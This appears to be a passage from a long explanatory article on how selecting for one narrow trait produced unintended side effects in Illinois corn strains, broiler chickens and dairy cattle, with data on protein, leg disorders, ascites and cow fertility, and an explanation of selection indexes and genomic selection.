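The high-protein forecast failed partly because growing conditions changed. The forecast was based on the first 50 generations, but from generation 53 the researchers fertilized the corn with nitrogen, which plants need to make protein. According to Dudley, the high-protein strain's gain rose from 1.4 to 2.6 g/kg per generation.

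The long response also depended on the large number of genes involved. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports at least 50 chromosome regions affecting oil, none of which accounted for more than 2% of the difference between the high and low strains. Dudley estimated that the variants favouring high oil had an average frequency of only about 20 to 25% in Burr's White. When selection raises the frequency p of such a variant from 20% to 50%, p(1 − p) grows from 0.16 to 0.25, so the variant contributes more variation. Dudley also found signs that some genes' effects depend on which other variants are present, so a variant that made no difference in 1896 could have become useful later. New mutations probably helped too.

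### Starch and the fixed total

Nobody selected on starch, but it fell sharply in both high strains. The table gives Dudley's figures from side-by-side trials, in g/kg.

| Strain | Generations | Oil | Protein | Starch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High oil | 65 to 100 | 161 → 224 | 148 → 158 | 435 → 336 |
| High protein | 67 to 99 | no significant change | 228 → 269 | 327 → 234 |

Some of this is arithmetic, because when one component takes up a larger share of the grain, the others together must take up a smaller one. In the high-protein strain, protein gained 41 g/kg and oil stayed about the same, so everything else together had to lose about 41 g/kg, but starch alone lost 93. In the high-oil strain, oil and protein together gained 73 g/kg and starch lost 99. Starch fell by more than the gains in oil and protein required in both strains, so either other components, such as fibre and sugars,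 also took up a larger share, or the measurements were somewhat off.

Selection on a percentage can also reward a plant for making less starch. A 300-milligram kernel with 30 milligrams of protein is 10% protein. If it stored 60 milligrams less starch, it would weigh 240 milligrams and be 12.5% protein, with no more protein than before. The high-protein strain does have small, compact kernels. When Heller measured total nitrogen in each plant's grain in 2015, the top 30 plants all came from a population other than the high-protein strain. Heller believes this population was an accidental mix of Illinois strains, and used it to start a new strain selected on total protein per plant.

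Starch and protein are also linked genetically. Dudley reviewed studies that crossed the high-protein and low-protein strains. Among the descendants, the correlation between starch and protein ranged from -0.82 to -0.96, and genetic correlations were similar. In one large study, 40 of the 50 chromosome regions that affected protein also affected starch. Nearby genes or single genes with several effects could explain the overlap. It could also arise because the percentages have a fixed total, so a gene that adds protein lowers starch's share even if the amount of starch stays the same. To separate these explanations, researchers would need the weight of each component per kernel as well as its percentage.

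The high-protein strain's extra protein was also of poor quality. Most of it was zein, a group of storage proteins that lack several amino acids people and animals need in their diet. Total protein was therefore an imperfect measure of the corn's nutritional value as feed.

### Oil and protein in each other's strains

In the 163 original ears, the correlation between oil and protein was about 0.04. Smith noticed that the correlation seemed to grow as selection went on, and the high-oil strain had more protein than the low-oil strain every year. Later crosses mostly gave small positive correlations.

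If protein and oil have a positive genetic correlation, selecting for higher protein should raise oil, and selecting for lower protein should lower it. Oil fell from 47 to 31 g/kg in the low-protein strain, as expected, but did not change in the high-protein strain over the first 70 generations.

The oil strains are even harder to explain with a single correlation. Dudley reports that protein rose from 109 to about 150 g/kg in both strains over the same 70 generations, but if protein followed oil, it should have fallen in the low-oil strain. The size of the low-oil strain's rise is uncertain, because Dudley also reports 118 g/kg for the generation 70 low-oil plants that researchers used in crosses, compared with 142 g/kg for the high-oil plants.

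The gap between the two oil strains fits a small positive correlation, but the rise in both needs a shared cause. Fertilizer is a good candidate, since it raises protein in corn grain and the researchers began using it in generation 53. Inbreeding might have contributed if weaker plants filled their kernels with less starch. The experiment had no strain grown in the same fields from randomly chosen ears, which would have helped test these ideas. The researchers can't grow the original corn for comparison either, because faculty threw out the seed in the 1920s, according to Lab Manager's *Yield-Boosting Stay-Green Gene Identified from 118-Year-Old Experiment in Corn*.

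### Yield, inbreeding and green leaves

Smith found that the high-protein strain yielded less grain, while the other three mostly kept up their yields. Both high strains had smaller ears than their low counterparts. Despite its lower yield, the high-protein strain produced more protein per acre in one year's test, about 520 pounds against an estimated 463 for a standard variety. That estimate assumes the standard variety had as much protein as the original Burr's White.

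Smith warned that inbreeding might have reduced the yields. The 1901 drought nearly destroyed the high-protein crop and left only five ears fit for seed, so the breeders added seed from a related plot. By 1908 every high-protein plant traced back through its mothers to a single ear from 1901, while the other strains traced back to two or three of the original ears. The strain that lost yield also had the narrowest recent ancestry, so its record alone can't show that higher protein caused the loss.

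By generation 70, all four strains were heavily inbred, with inbreeding coefficients above 0.8 according to Dudley. The coefficient is the chance that a plant's two copies of a gene both descend from the same copy in the founding population. Inbreeding this high can weaken plants whatever trait the breeder selects for, because it comes from using few parents. A breeder can reduce it by keeping more families while still selecting on the same score.

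Selection on protein also had a side effect on how leaves aged. By the 1930s, researchers had noticed that low-protein plants stayed green later in the season than high-protein plants. In *Identification and characterization of a novel stay‐green QTL that increases yield*, Zhang, Fengler and colleagues (2019) traced much of the difference to one gene, *nac7*, which speeds up the ageing of leaves. The low-protein line carries a damaged copy. When the team suppressed the gene in modern corn, the leaves stayed green longer, and in two years of field trials hybrids yielded an average of 0.29 tonnes more per hectare.

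The mutation, which turned out to be useful for yield, probably arose during the century of selection for low protein, since researchers have not found it in other corn. Selection might have favoured it, because ageing leaves send nitrogen to the grain. But suppressing the gene did not significantly change grain nitrogen in the modern line that Zhang and colleagues tested. The damaged copy may lower protein only together with the low-protein strain's other genes, or it may have spread by chance in a small, inbred population.

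### Reverse selection and the high-protein plateau

After 48 generations, the researchers started a new line from each strain and selected it in the opposite direction to test whether selection had used up the genetic variation. If every plant in a strain had carried the same variants, reversing the selection would have had no effect, at least until new mutations appeared.

The reversed high-protein line responded quickly. After 12 cycles its protein no longer overlapped with that of the high-protein strain, and by cycle 31 it was nearly as low as in the low-protein strain. The reversed low-protein line responded more slowly, but by 2015 its protein had reached 176 g/kg, well above the level in the original variety. Starch also recovered, moving in the opposite direction to protein in both reversed lines.

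These results show that a strain can look very different from its ancestors and still carry much of the variation needed to reverse the change. But reverse selection can't restore a variant that inbreeding has removed from a strain entirely, so the breeder has to wait for a new mutation or cross in other corn. Researchers started a second reversed line from the low-protein strain after more than 90 generations of selection, and it made no progress in 16 cycles. Protein then jumped, which Heller attributes to a mix-up of seed or pollen.

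By 2017 the high-protein strain was the only one of the original four that researchers were still selecting. It had reached cycle 116, and Heller found no upward trend in its yearly averages since 1978. Weather and changes of instrument affect those averages, so the plateau probably began later. When Heller grew old and new seed in the same season, plants from 1964 seed averaged 222 g/kg of protein, those from 2001 seed 292 and those from 2015 seed 268. Protein had evidently risen between 1964 and 2001. The drop after 2001 may not be genetic, since floods hit the newest plants hardest, but there is no sign of further progress after about cycle 100.

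The high-protein strain had not run out of heritable variation. Researchers started two more reversed lines from the strain at cycle 100, and protein fell in both. The line whose protein fell faster shares some genetic patterns with the older reversed line. Heller suggests that selection may be favouring the same variants in both, or that the two crossed by accident. The other new line lost about 6.8 g/kg per cycle over 15 cycles, while the high-protein strain drifted down by 2.9. The strain still responded to selection for less protein after it had stopped responding to selection for more, so either the variants that raise protein had run out or the plants were near a physical limit.

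## Broiler chickens: fast growth and its health costs

Universities in Canada and the United States have kept flocks of broilers, the chickens that farmers raise for meat, that descend from ordinary meat chickens of the 1950s and that nobody has selected since. Researchers can therefore raise old and modern birds together, whereas the Illinois researchers had no unselected corn to grow beside their strains.

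Broiler breeding is also close to a pure case of optimizing a narrow score. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998) reviewed over 100 references on broilers, turkeys, pigs and dairy cattle in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*. They described poultry breeding as intense selection, over short generations, almost solely for body weight at a certain age. They found their most striking examples of harm in broilers.

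### Old and new birds on old and new feed

Feed improved along with the birds, so a modern flock's weight alone can't show how much of the gain came from selection. *Growth, livability, and feed conversion of 1957 versus 2001 broilers* (2003) separated the effects of selection and feed. The researchers raised a strain unselected since 1957 and the 2001 version of the Ross 308, a commercial broiler, each on a typical 1957 diet and on a typical 2001 diet. The table gives average weights at 42 days and the grams of feed eaten per gram of weight gained.

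| Strain | 1957 diet | 2001 diet |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 539 g (2.34) | 578 g (2.14) |
| 2001 | 2,126 g (1.92) | 2,672 g (1.62) |

The birds in each column ate the same feed, so the difference in their weights is genetic. Of the total gain of 2,133 g, the change of strain accounts for 1,587 g on the old diet (74%) and 2,094 g on the new one (98%). No single percentage is correct, because the new diet added 546 g to the modern birds and only 39 g to the old ones. The average of 86% agrees with the 85 to 90% that Rauw and colleagues quote from an earlier trial. Dawkins and Layton (2012), in *Breeding for better welfare*, cite a much lower estimate, 50 to 60% of the increase in growth rate, which is hard to reconcile with these four weights.

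A later experiment at the University of Alberta added a strain unselected since 1978 and gave all the birds the same modern feed. At 56 days the 1957 birds averaged 905 g, the 1978 birds 1,808 g and the 2005 birds 4,202 g. The main breast muscle also makes up a larger share of body mass in modern birds. At five weeks it is nearly 18% in the modern Ross 708, compared with about 9% in a strain unselected since the 1950s, according to *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry*.

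Few birds died in the 2003 side-by-side trial, but mortality in the modern strain was about twice that in the old one. Rauw and colleagues report an earlier comparison in which 9.7% of 1991 commercial birds had died by 42 days, compared with 2.2% of the 1957 strain. The old strain is not the direct ancestor of the modern birds, so some of the gap may come from differences between their founders.

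### Leg disorders

A young broiler puts a heavy load on bones that are still forming. In tibial dyschondroplasia, cartilage near the top of the shin bone fails to turn into bone. In the same 1991 comparison, 47.5% of the commercial birds had it, compared with 1.2% of the old strain. The long bones of the leg can also bend or twist, and bacteria can infect damaged bone.

The largest survey of how well broilers walk, *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles, Kestin and colleagues, 2008), covered 176 British flocks belonging to five companies that together produced over half of the country's broilers. Trained vets scored about 51,000 birds shortly before slaughter, from 0 (normal) to 5 (unable to stand). Weighted by flock size, 27.6% of birds scored 3 or more, which means an obvious defect that hampers movement, including 3.3% that could barely walk or could not walk at all. These birds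 are probably in pain. *In pursuit of a better broiler* cites experiments in which lame birds chose feed containing painkillers, and others in which painkillers helped them walk better.

The true rate may have been higher, since two other large companies declined to take part and farms had already culled some of the lamest birds.

Knowles and colleagues also looked at which flocks walked better. A flock's average walking score was 0.048 worse for each extra day of age and 0.079 better for each extra hour of darkness a day. Birds eat little or nothing in the dark, so they grow more slowly. Flocks also walked better when they were fed whole wheat, which is slow to digest, or pellets that crumbled, which birds eat more slowly. Flocks entirely of one of the two main commercial breeds scored 0.24 better than flocks entirely of the other. These are associations between flocks, and they don't compare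 modern birds with unselected ones, but most of them suggest that faster growth makes walking worse.

They also suggest that companies could improve without switching to a different breed. On first visits, 8.5% of one company's birds scored 3 or more, compared with 22.7% to 29.7% at the other four companies.

Breeders reply that they have selected for better legs for decades. Kapell, Hill and colleagues, in *Twenty-five years of selection for improved leg health in purebred broiler lines*, tracked three lines used to breed the Ross 308 and 708. Five of the six authors worked for Aviagen, the company that owns the lines. In 1984 Mercer and Hill studied the same lines and predicted that programmes selecting for weight would at best keep leg defects from increasing. The company then selected harder for leg health. Trained scorers examined each bird at five or six weeks and discarded any with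 bent leg bones or crooked toes. From 1990 the company also X-rayed the remaining male candidates for tibial dyschondroplasia, and it used relatives' records to avoid families prone to defects.

Between 1985 and 2010, long-bone deformities fell by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points a year. Tibial dyschondroplasia fell by 0.4 to 1.2 points a year from 1990. Body weight meanwhile rose by 34 to 39 g a year, so the prediction was wrong.

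The genetic correlations between weight and leg problems help explain why. They were unfavourable but fairly weak, from 0.09 to 0.37, so direct selection for sound legs could outweigh the side effect of selecting for weight, even though the leg problems had low heritabilities.

It is less certain how much the birds themselves improved, because Kapell and colleagues did not correct the trends for changes in feed, lighting and litter. The X-rays covered only males that had passed the earlier inspection, and the recorded rate of tibial dyschondroplasia jumped in 2007 when the company bought a more accurate device. Hock burn, a skin sore on the leg joint, had almost disappeared by 2010, but good litter had been hiding inherited differences in susceptibility. Staff then reduced the amount of fresh litter they added to expose those differences, and the rate rose again, as they had expected.

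Such differences arise unintentionally in ordinary farming. Pedigree birds live on farms with strict protection against disease, and a line that stays healthy there may do worse in a commercial shed. Dawkins and Layton point out that heritabilities and genetic correlations from one environment don't carry over reliably to another, so commercial flocks need monitoring as well.

Commercial data are limited. Kapell and colleagues cite Canadian slaughterhouse records showing that condemnations for twisted legs fell from 4.8 per 10,000 birds in 1999 to 0.2 in 2007. But more than a quarter of British birds walked badly, so rates that low can include only the most extreme cases. *Managing health issues in broilers* (2026) concludes that breeding has reduced leg problems, but that fast-growing broilers still have gait scores indicating impaired walking. It also notes that selection decisions take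 about four years to show in commercial flocks, and calls for current data.

A Danish study, *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death*, found leg disorders in more than 10% of the birds that died or were killed on the farm. The rate did not differ significantly between production types, although earlier work had found worse legs in fast-growing strains. The Danish figure covers only dead birds, so it is a poor guide to how many living birds are lame. For that, the study still cites the 27.6% from 2008. Breeders may soon have better figures of their own, since *Genetics of gait score in broilers*, by Kapell, Duggan and colleagues, lists walking ability among the traits in poultry breeding goals.

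### Heart, lungs and breast muscle

More muscle needs more oxygen, so the heart has to pump more blood through the lungs. In susceptible birds, the blood vessels of the lungs can't carry the extra flow without a rise in pressure, which overloads the right side of the heart. As that side fails, fluid leaks into the abdomen and builds up, a condition called ascites.

Ascites used to be a disease of high altitudes, where the air has less oxygen. Rauw and colleagues report that from about 1980 it also appeared in broilers at lower altitudes, even at sea level, and that in the Netherlands it became a more common cause of death as growth rates rose. *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* attributes ascites to muscles that outgrew the heart and lungs. It also describes a comparison of two strains in which the one that gained more weight had more deaths from ascites.

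Feed efficiency may add to the risk of heart failure and ascites. The birds that need the least feed per gram of growth tend to have low metabolic rates and consume little oxygen, and Rauw and colleagues found both conditions common among fast growers of this kind. Feed efficiency does not measure either condition, so a breeder who selects on it would see only that the birds were cheap to raise.

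Recent reviews disagree about how closely fast growth is linked to heart failure. Faunalytics' *The Weight Of Evidence Against Fast Growth*, an animal advocacy group's summary of a scientific review, reports that ascites and sudden death from heart failure are virtually absent in slower-growing breeds. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* says that blood vessels in the lungs can fail to keep up with muscle growth, but warns against concluding that rapid growth inevitably causes heart failure.

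Survival records support that warning. Breeders have included survival in their goals. In Dutch industry figures cited by Kapell and colleagues, survival rose from 94.8% in 1986 to 96.3% in 2009, while live weight rose from 1.9 to 2.2 kg. Better housing and veterinary care could account for part of the rise in survival, and the figures don't separate heart failure from other causes of death.

The breast muscle can also outgrow its blood supply. After hatching, the muscle grows mainly by enlarging its existing fibres. If a fibre doubles in diameter, its cross-section quadruples but its surface area per unit of length only doubles, so oxygen has further to travel and less surface to enter through relative to the fibre's volume. The number of capillaries does not always rise in proportion. Poorly supplied fibres are more easily damaged, and in the worst cases scar tissue and fat replace them,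 leaving a hard or streaky fillet.

Selection may also have changed the type of muscle fibre in broilers. Rauw and colleagues describe work by Henckel, who found surprisingly few slow fibres, which need oxygen, and many fast fibres, which can work without it. Fast fibres have more potential for growth, so selecting for growth could have favoured them. Henckel suspected that such birds would be very sensitive to stress, as pigs with similar muscle are. By pork trade standards, the muscles would have counted as pale, soft and watery, a defect that customers can see, unlike leg problems.

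### Hungry parents

Broilers go to slaughter at five or six weeks, but their parents, known as broiler breeders, carry the same genes for growth and have to reach adulthood and reproduce. Breeders that eat freely become obese. The males then lose fertility and have trouble mating, and the females release several yolks at once and lay fewer eggs. In one selection experiment that Rauw and colleagues report, 17.1% of eggs from a high-weight line were defective, compared with 2.4% from a low-weight line.

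Farmers prevent most of this by rationing feed. Dawkins and Layton report that growing breeders often receive only 25 to 50% of what they would eat given unlimited feed. Rationing greatly improves their health and fertility, but the birds show signs of chronic hunger. Adding fibre to the feed fills the gut but may not end the hunger. As broilers have become faster-growing, farmers have had to ration more strictly. According to *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition*, breeders now carry about half the body fat they did 30 years ago.

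The hunger is partly a direct result of the score. Most of the inherited variation in weight gain is associated with variation in how much birds eat, so breeders who select the heaviest birds also select the hungriest. Rauw and colleagues describe two experiments on lines bred for high and low weight. In one, damaging a part of the brain that normally stops birds from overeating made the low-weight hens obese, as expected, but did not change the high-weight hens, which suggests that selection had already impaired their sense of fullness. In the other, force-feeding showed that newly hatched low-weight chicks could hold 150% more than they ate voluntarily, while high-weight chicks were already eating as much as they could hold.

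Breeders could in principle select for fast growth in chicks and slow growth in adults, because partly different sets of genes control growth at different ages. Dawkins and Layton cite experiments that selected separately on growth at 14 days and body fat at 42 days, and produced birds that grew fast early without becoming fat. When they wrote, nobody had shown that parents bred this way could eat freely and still produce commercially competitive broilers.

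### Resource allocation theory

Rauw and colleagues explain much of this damage with resource allocation theory, which Goddard and Beilharz developed in the 1970s from an earlier idea of Rendel's. In this theory, growth, reproduction, movement and defence against disease compete for one supply of energy and nutrients. Suppose a bird takes in 100 units and spends 40 on growth, which leaves 60 for everything else. If selection raises growth to 60 units and intake to 110, only 50 are left, but if intake rises to 130, 70 are left. The theory therefore predicts harm only when the resources used for production increase by more than intake does.

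It also predicts that traits outside the breeding goal will lose resources first, and that the loss may not show until the animal faces an infection, a heat wave or poor feed, because the lost resources were its reserve for coping with such stresses.

Disease studies fit the idea that selection for growth can degrade other qualities, since a heavy body doesn't obviously make an infection worse mechanically. In a natural outbreak of erysipelas, a bacterial disease, 11.8% of turkeys from a line selected for weight died, against 1.6% of an unselected line. When researchers infected birds from both lines with Newcastle disease virus, 32.5% of the selected line died, against 15.8% of the unselected line. Fast-growing broilers also produced fewer antibodies after a test injection. But other immune defenses, including the cells that kill infected cells, worked about as well in modern birds as in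 unselected ones, so selection had not weakened the whole immune system.

Other results count against a simple version of the theory. Broiler breeders do better with less feed and worse with more, the opposite of what we would expect if a shortage of energy were the problem. Efficient birds were also healthier than birds selected for weight in an experiment by Leenstra that Rauw and colleagues cite. The theory suggests they should be the least healthy, because they have less energy to spare. In the experiment, 28% of males from the line selected for weight had severe tibial dyschondroplasia, compared with 3% of males from the line selected for low feed use per gram of growth. Mortality was 7.4% in the first line and 2.0% in the second.

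The scarce resource could be something inside the bird, such as lung capacity, or the bird's genes could commit it to growth however much it eats. But if researchers name the scarce resource only after seeing which organ failed, no result could contradict resource allocation theory. *Feed efficiency and resource allocation trade-offs* makes the related point that predicting the consequences for breeding depends on deriving testable predictions from the framework. Disproportionate growth seems a more direct explanation for leg and heart problems, and a 2024 review by Huber takes disproportion as its main hypothesis for disease in high-producing animals.

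The pedigree lines that gained weight while their legs improved are a further, limited difficulty for the argument that selecting for growth harms health. Rauw and colleagues accepted that selecting on more traits could prevent side effects, but expected production to improve more slowly as a result. The Aviagen study could not test this because it had no matching line selected on weight alone.

Dawkins and Layton argue that growth and welfare don't have to conflict. They point out that some wild birds, such as the red knot and the greater snow goose, grow very fast in the short Arctic summer and stay healthy. In the wild, a chick whose skeleton can't carry its weight dies, so natural selection improves bones and growth together. On this view, broilers have health problems because breeders selected for growth without requiring the rest of the body to keep up.

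Dawkins and Layton's other main example is weaker. Heavier birds walked worse on average in a sample of 173 broilers, but 54 walked perfectly, and 21 of those weighed at least 2 kg at 63 days. That is light for a modern broiler, since the Ross 308 birds in the 2003 trial weighed 2.7 kg at 42 days and 3.9 kg at 56. The sample shows that the correlation has exceptions, but not that birds can walk perfectly at full commercial growth or that the exceptions would pass their good legs to their chicks. Dawkins and Layton call for small breeding experiments to find out, and concede that people may still have to choose between welfare and production.

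### Unseen and tolerated harms

Breeders missed some of the damage because it wasn't visible in the birds they were selecting. A chicken with early tibial dyschondroplasia can look sound, and a line with poor disease resistance can thrive on a protected farm. Better measurement is the first step in these cases, because breeders can't select against a defect without knowing which birds have it. The measurement also has to be good enough to distinguish between candidates. Verschuren and Knap (2023) recall in *The future of pig and poultry breeding* that pig breeders judged legs by eye for 20 years, effectively as good or bad, and made no genetic progress.

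Farmers and scientists have known for decades about lameness in commercial flocks and hunger in breeding birds. Farmers can still sell lame birds that reach slaughter weight, and breeding birds continue to lay when hungry. Knowles and colleagues concluded that the changes most likely to improve walking would probably also reduce growth and production.

Farmers have also found ways to limit the losses that do cost them money. Misztal and Lourenco, in *Positive and Negative Impacts of Genomic Selection*, list controlled lighting to curb appetite, extra males to replace those that die, antibiotics for susceptible flocks and new heating schedules for eggs that hatch poorly. These measures keep production up while the inherited problem remains or worsens. Misztal and Lourenco add that all the breeding companies ran into similar problems at the same time, so inbreeding or bad luck in a single flock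 is an unlikely explanation.

Slower-growing broilers need more feed, which helps explain why the industry tolerates the harm. According to calculations in *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits*, a bird that took 56 days to reach 2.2 kg, instead of the current 34 or 35, would need 27% more feed energy. By the same calculations, even faster growth would bring little gain, since broilers at the apparent biological limit of growth would reach slaughter weight only 1.2 days sooner than today's, on 8% less feed energy.

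## Dairy cows and caged hens: changing what the breeder scores

Dairy breeders selected for milk for decades while fertility fell, and then added fertility to the score. National dairy records cover both milk and fertility before and after that change, whereas the evidence that broiler legs improved comes mostly from one company's own lines. An experiment with caged hens changed the score differently, by rating whole cages instead of single birds.

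### Forty years of selection for milk

Between 1964 and 2004, the annual milk yield of Holsteins, the largest dairy breed in the United States, rose from 6,309 to 11,324 kg per cow. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that the time cows needed to conceive grew by about 30 days over the same period. The usual American measure of fertility is daughter pregnancy rate, the percentage of cows available for breeding that become pregnant in each 21-day period. *Identification of genes associated with reproductive function in dairy cattle* equates one point of this rate with four days between calving and conception, so 30 extra days correspond to a fall of about 7.5 points.

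Selection for milk was probably the main cause of the fall in fertility. Since 1964 the University of Minnesota has kept two Holstein lines under the same management, one selected for milk and one unselected. In the selected line, milk rose and pregnancy rate fell almost linearly, following the national trends, while neither changed in the unselected line. Worse feed or housing would have affected both lines. Inbreeding may have contributed, as it probably did in the Illinois corn. Brito, Bédère and colleagues (2021) report in *Genetic selection of high-yielding dairy cattle toward sustainable farming systems* that inbreeding has risen substantially in the main dairy breeds and harms reproduction.

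Ma and colleagues also compared the DNA of selected and unselected cattle at 45,878 markers. At about 40% of them, the frequency of a variant had changed by at least 10 percentage points, more than almost any difference they found between herds with the same breeding goals. They identified 234 regions of DNA that showed signs of selection, and 125 of these contained or lay near genes with a known role in fertility. In these regions, the variants that raised milk tended to lower pregnancy rate, more strongly than in the genome as a whole. This is better evidence than the overlap with fertility genes, which is weak evidence by itself because many genes affect fertility. Selection had not driven any variant to 100%, so the breed still had the variation it needed to recover.

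A physiological explanation is also plausible. Brito and colleagues explain that high-yielding cows often use more energy in early lactation than they take in, which leads to metabolic disease. Farmers want cows to conceive again only a few months after calving, so the demands of milk production and pregnancy come close together.

The genetic correlation between milk and fertility is fairly weak, and estimates differ between populations. Brito and colleagues' review describes it as negative. Cuyabano, Croiseau and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic correlation*, used -0.2 to simulate the classic trade-off, but their estimate from about 800,000 French Montbéliarde cows was slightly favourable, at 0.05. Separate estimates for the daughters of each of 207 widely used bulls ranged from roughly -0.15 to 0.15. At -0.2, small losses in each generation still add up over 40 years.

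### How management hid part of the decline

Breeders knew that fertility might suffer. *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions* describes how they expected selection on milk alone to give the fastest progress in milk, and better management to make up for any inherited loss of fertility. They were right about milk, but better management did not make up for the lost fertility.

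A herd's observed pregnancy rate is the sum of a genetic part and an environmental part. If the genetic part falls by five points while better feeding and veterinary care add three, the farmer sees a loss of only two. Misztal and Lourenco list some of the remedies farmers adopted: sprinklers and fans for cows that suffered in the heat, timed insemination when it was hard to tell which cows were fertile, and sex-sorted semen when too few heifers survived to replace the herd. As with broilers, these remedies did not correct the inherited problem.

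Management did not hide everything, since the observed pregnancy rate of American Holsteins also fell from the 1960s until about 2000.

### Fertility enters the score

The Scandinavian countries were the first to include fertility in their national breeding scores. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* dates Norway's decision to 1972. Norway measured fertility as the share of young females that did not need another insemination within 56 days of the first.

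Three decades later, in 2003, the United States introduced a national genetic evaluation of daughter pregnancy rate. *Genome-wide association and genomic prediction for a reproductive index summarizing fertility outcomes* points out that this measure ignores how many inseminations a cow needed and whether anyone tried to breed her. From 2010, the American evaluations also covered the conception rates of cows and heifers.

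Fertility then improved, but *Genome-Wide Association Study of Daughter Pregnancy Rate in Crossbred Dairy Cows* reports that it has not fully recovered. Brito and colleagues split the official American trend into genetic and environmental parts and found that most of the improvement was environmental. The genetic part had risen only slightly, and they expected it to take several more generations to return to its original level.

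The timing also suggests that the new score did not start the recovery. Pregnancy rates began rising around 2000, before the 2003 evaluation and well before the daughters of any bull chosen on it were giving milk. Better management is the most likely cause. Earlier changes in breeding could have helped, since the national evaluations had been adding traits other than production since 1994.

Breeding for fertility makes a large difference to individual cows. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* describes a comparison of cows under the same reproductive programme, grouped by the pregnancy rate predicted from their DNA. Among cows that had calved once, the top quarter became pregnant after 165 days on average and the bottom quarter after 195. Among older cows, the figures were 140 and 176. These gaps are about as large as the national decline in fertility between 1964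 and 2004.

### How a selection index works

To select on several traits at once, breeders combine them in a selection index, a weighted sum that gives each animal a single score. The American geneticist L. N. Hazel worked out in 1943 how to choose the weights for farm animals. The breeder first decides what a unit of each trait is worth, which defines the goal:

$$H = v_1 g_1 + v_2 g_2,$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are an animal's breeding values for the two traits and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are their economic values. Nobody can observe breeding values directly, so the breeder scores animals on their records, $x_1$ and $x_2$:

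$$I = b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2, \qquad \mathbf{b} = \mathbf{P}^{-1}\mathbf{G}\mathbf{v}.$$

The matrix P holds the variances and covariances of the records, and G holds the covariances between the records and the breeding values. With these weights, the score I tracks the goal H as closely as the records allow. A trait with unreliable records gets less weight than its value alone would justify, and a record of one trait can count as evidence about another.

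The trade-off is easiest to see when the records are good enough that the breeder effectively knows each bull's breeding values. In this example, both traits are measured in genetic standard deviations and have a correlation of -0.2. The breeder keeps the best 20% of bulls, which gives a selection intensity of 1.4. The table shows how far the chosen bulls exceed the average bull. Their offspring inherit half of these differences.

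| Weight on milk : fertility | Milk | Fertility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | +1.40 | -0.28 |
| 5 : 1 | +1.37 | 0 |
| 4 : 1 | +1.36 | +0.07 |
| 1 : 1 | +0.89 | +0.89 |

When breeders give fertility one-fifth as much weight as milk, fertility stops declining and progress in milk slows by only 2%. With a little more weight, fertility begins to rise.

This works because a negative correlation is an average tendency, and individual animals depart from it. If the traits have bell-shaped distributions and a correlation of -0.2, about 22% of bulls are above average for both, compared with 25% if the traits were unrelated. The breeder can produce the next generation from those bulls. A breeder who keeps the second trait constant gets a fraction $\sqrt{1 - r_G^2}$ of the progress that selecting on the first trait alone would give. That fraction is 98% at a correlation of -0.2, 80% at -0.6 and 44% at -0.9.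 Progress stops altogether only at -1, because then no animal is better than average in both.

Holding fertility steady slows progress in milk more when the records are poor. Suppose a breeder chooses among cows using one record of each trait, with heritabilities of 0.3 for milk and 0.04 for fertility and no correlation between the records themselves. Holding fertility steady then reduces progress in milk by about 16%, because most of the difference between two cows' fertility records has nothing to do with their genes.

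Dairy breeders compensate for low heritability by averaging the records of a bull's daughters. At a heritability of 0.04, the reliability of the average (the squared correlation between a bull's estimated and true breeding values) is n/(n + 99) for n daughters in comparable conditions. Reliability is about 50% with 100 daughters and about 83% with 500. A weakly inherited trait can therefore respond well to selection if enough farms record it. Developers of language models can also add up several rewards, but they too need a usable measurement of each quality.

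Selecting on two traits tends to make the correlation between them more negative, but this may depend on what causes the correlation. In Cuyabano and colleagues' simulations, the correlation between milk and fertility became more negative over 40 generations when ordinary genes with opposing effects linked the traits, but not when a hidden trait produced the link. *Trajectories of genetic correlations in populations under selection* examined 30 years of French Holstein records and found that correlations change under selection. If a correlation moved from -0.2 to -0.6, keeping fertility constant would reduce progress in milk by 20% instead of 2%.

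### Genomic selection and late records

Dairy breeders traditionally could not judge a young bull's breeding value until his daughters had been milked. Genomic selection estimates it from his DNA while he is still a calf, using the records of other animals that carry the same variants. *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* dates the first official American genomic evaluations to January 2009. Within a few years, most inseminations used bulls that had only genomic evaluations. The generation interval, the average age of parents when their offspring are born, fell from seven years to under 2.5 for one group of sires, according to *Assessment of Genetic and Health Management of Tunisian Holstein Dairy Herds*.

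Faster turnover also speeds up side effects. If an unscored trait loses 0.1 standard deviations per generation, it loses about 0.14 in ten years when generations are seven years apart and 0.4 when they are 2.5 years apart. Breeders still have to wait just as long for records from a bull's daughters. He is about four years old before the first of them have grown up, calved and had a chance to conceive again, and by then his sons may already be fathers.

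Misztal and Lourenco (2024), in *Potential negative effects of genomic selection*, warned that genomic selection was already causing harm. Production traits have higher heritabilities and better records than most health traits, so genomic selection speeds up their improvement most, and neglected traits change according to their genetic correlations with them. Farm management is not improving any faster than before, so it may no longer make up for the losses in neglected traits. Misztal and Lourenco also expect the correlations to worsen. If breeders keep using old estimates of these correlations, even the traits in the index will not improve as planned.

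The evidence of harm is thin. It consists of what Misztal and Lourenco call unofficial reports from the industry, which for dairy cattle include short teats, more calf deaths and greater sensitivity to heat. The evidence that correlations between traits shift is better, but it comes mainly from other species. *Estimation of heritabilities and genetic correlations by time slices* describes a commercial pig population in which a growth trait's heritability halved within a few years of genomic selection and its correlation with a fitness trait became 50% more antagonistic.

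Genomic selection has so far helped fertility in cows. Daughter pregnancy rate was among the traits that responded most dramatically in the United States, according to the Tunisian study. This fits with Misztal and Lourenco, who accept that genomic selection can improve fitness traits that farms record widely. They estimate that cattle breeders have about one fertility record for every production record, while pig breeders have one for every 15 and breeders of laying hens one for every 200. They therefore expect more trouble in pigs and chickens than in dairy cows.

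The warning applies more strongly to traits that few farms record. Misztal and Lourenco put the genetic correlation between milk production and heat tolerance at about -0.4. They describe a continuing decline in heat tolerance, partly offset by selection for fertility and survival. Scoring one neglected trait can therefore protect another. Breeders can also score heat tolerance directly. Brito and colleagues report that Australia has introduced a genetic evaluation for it.

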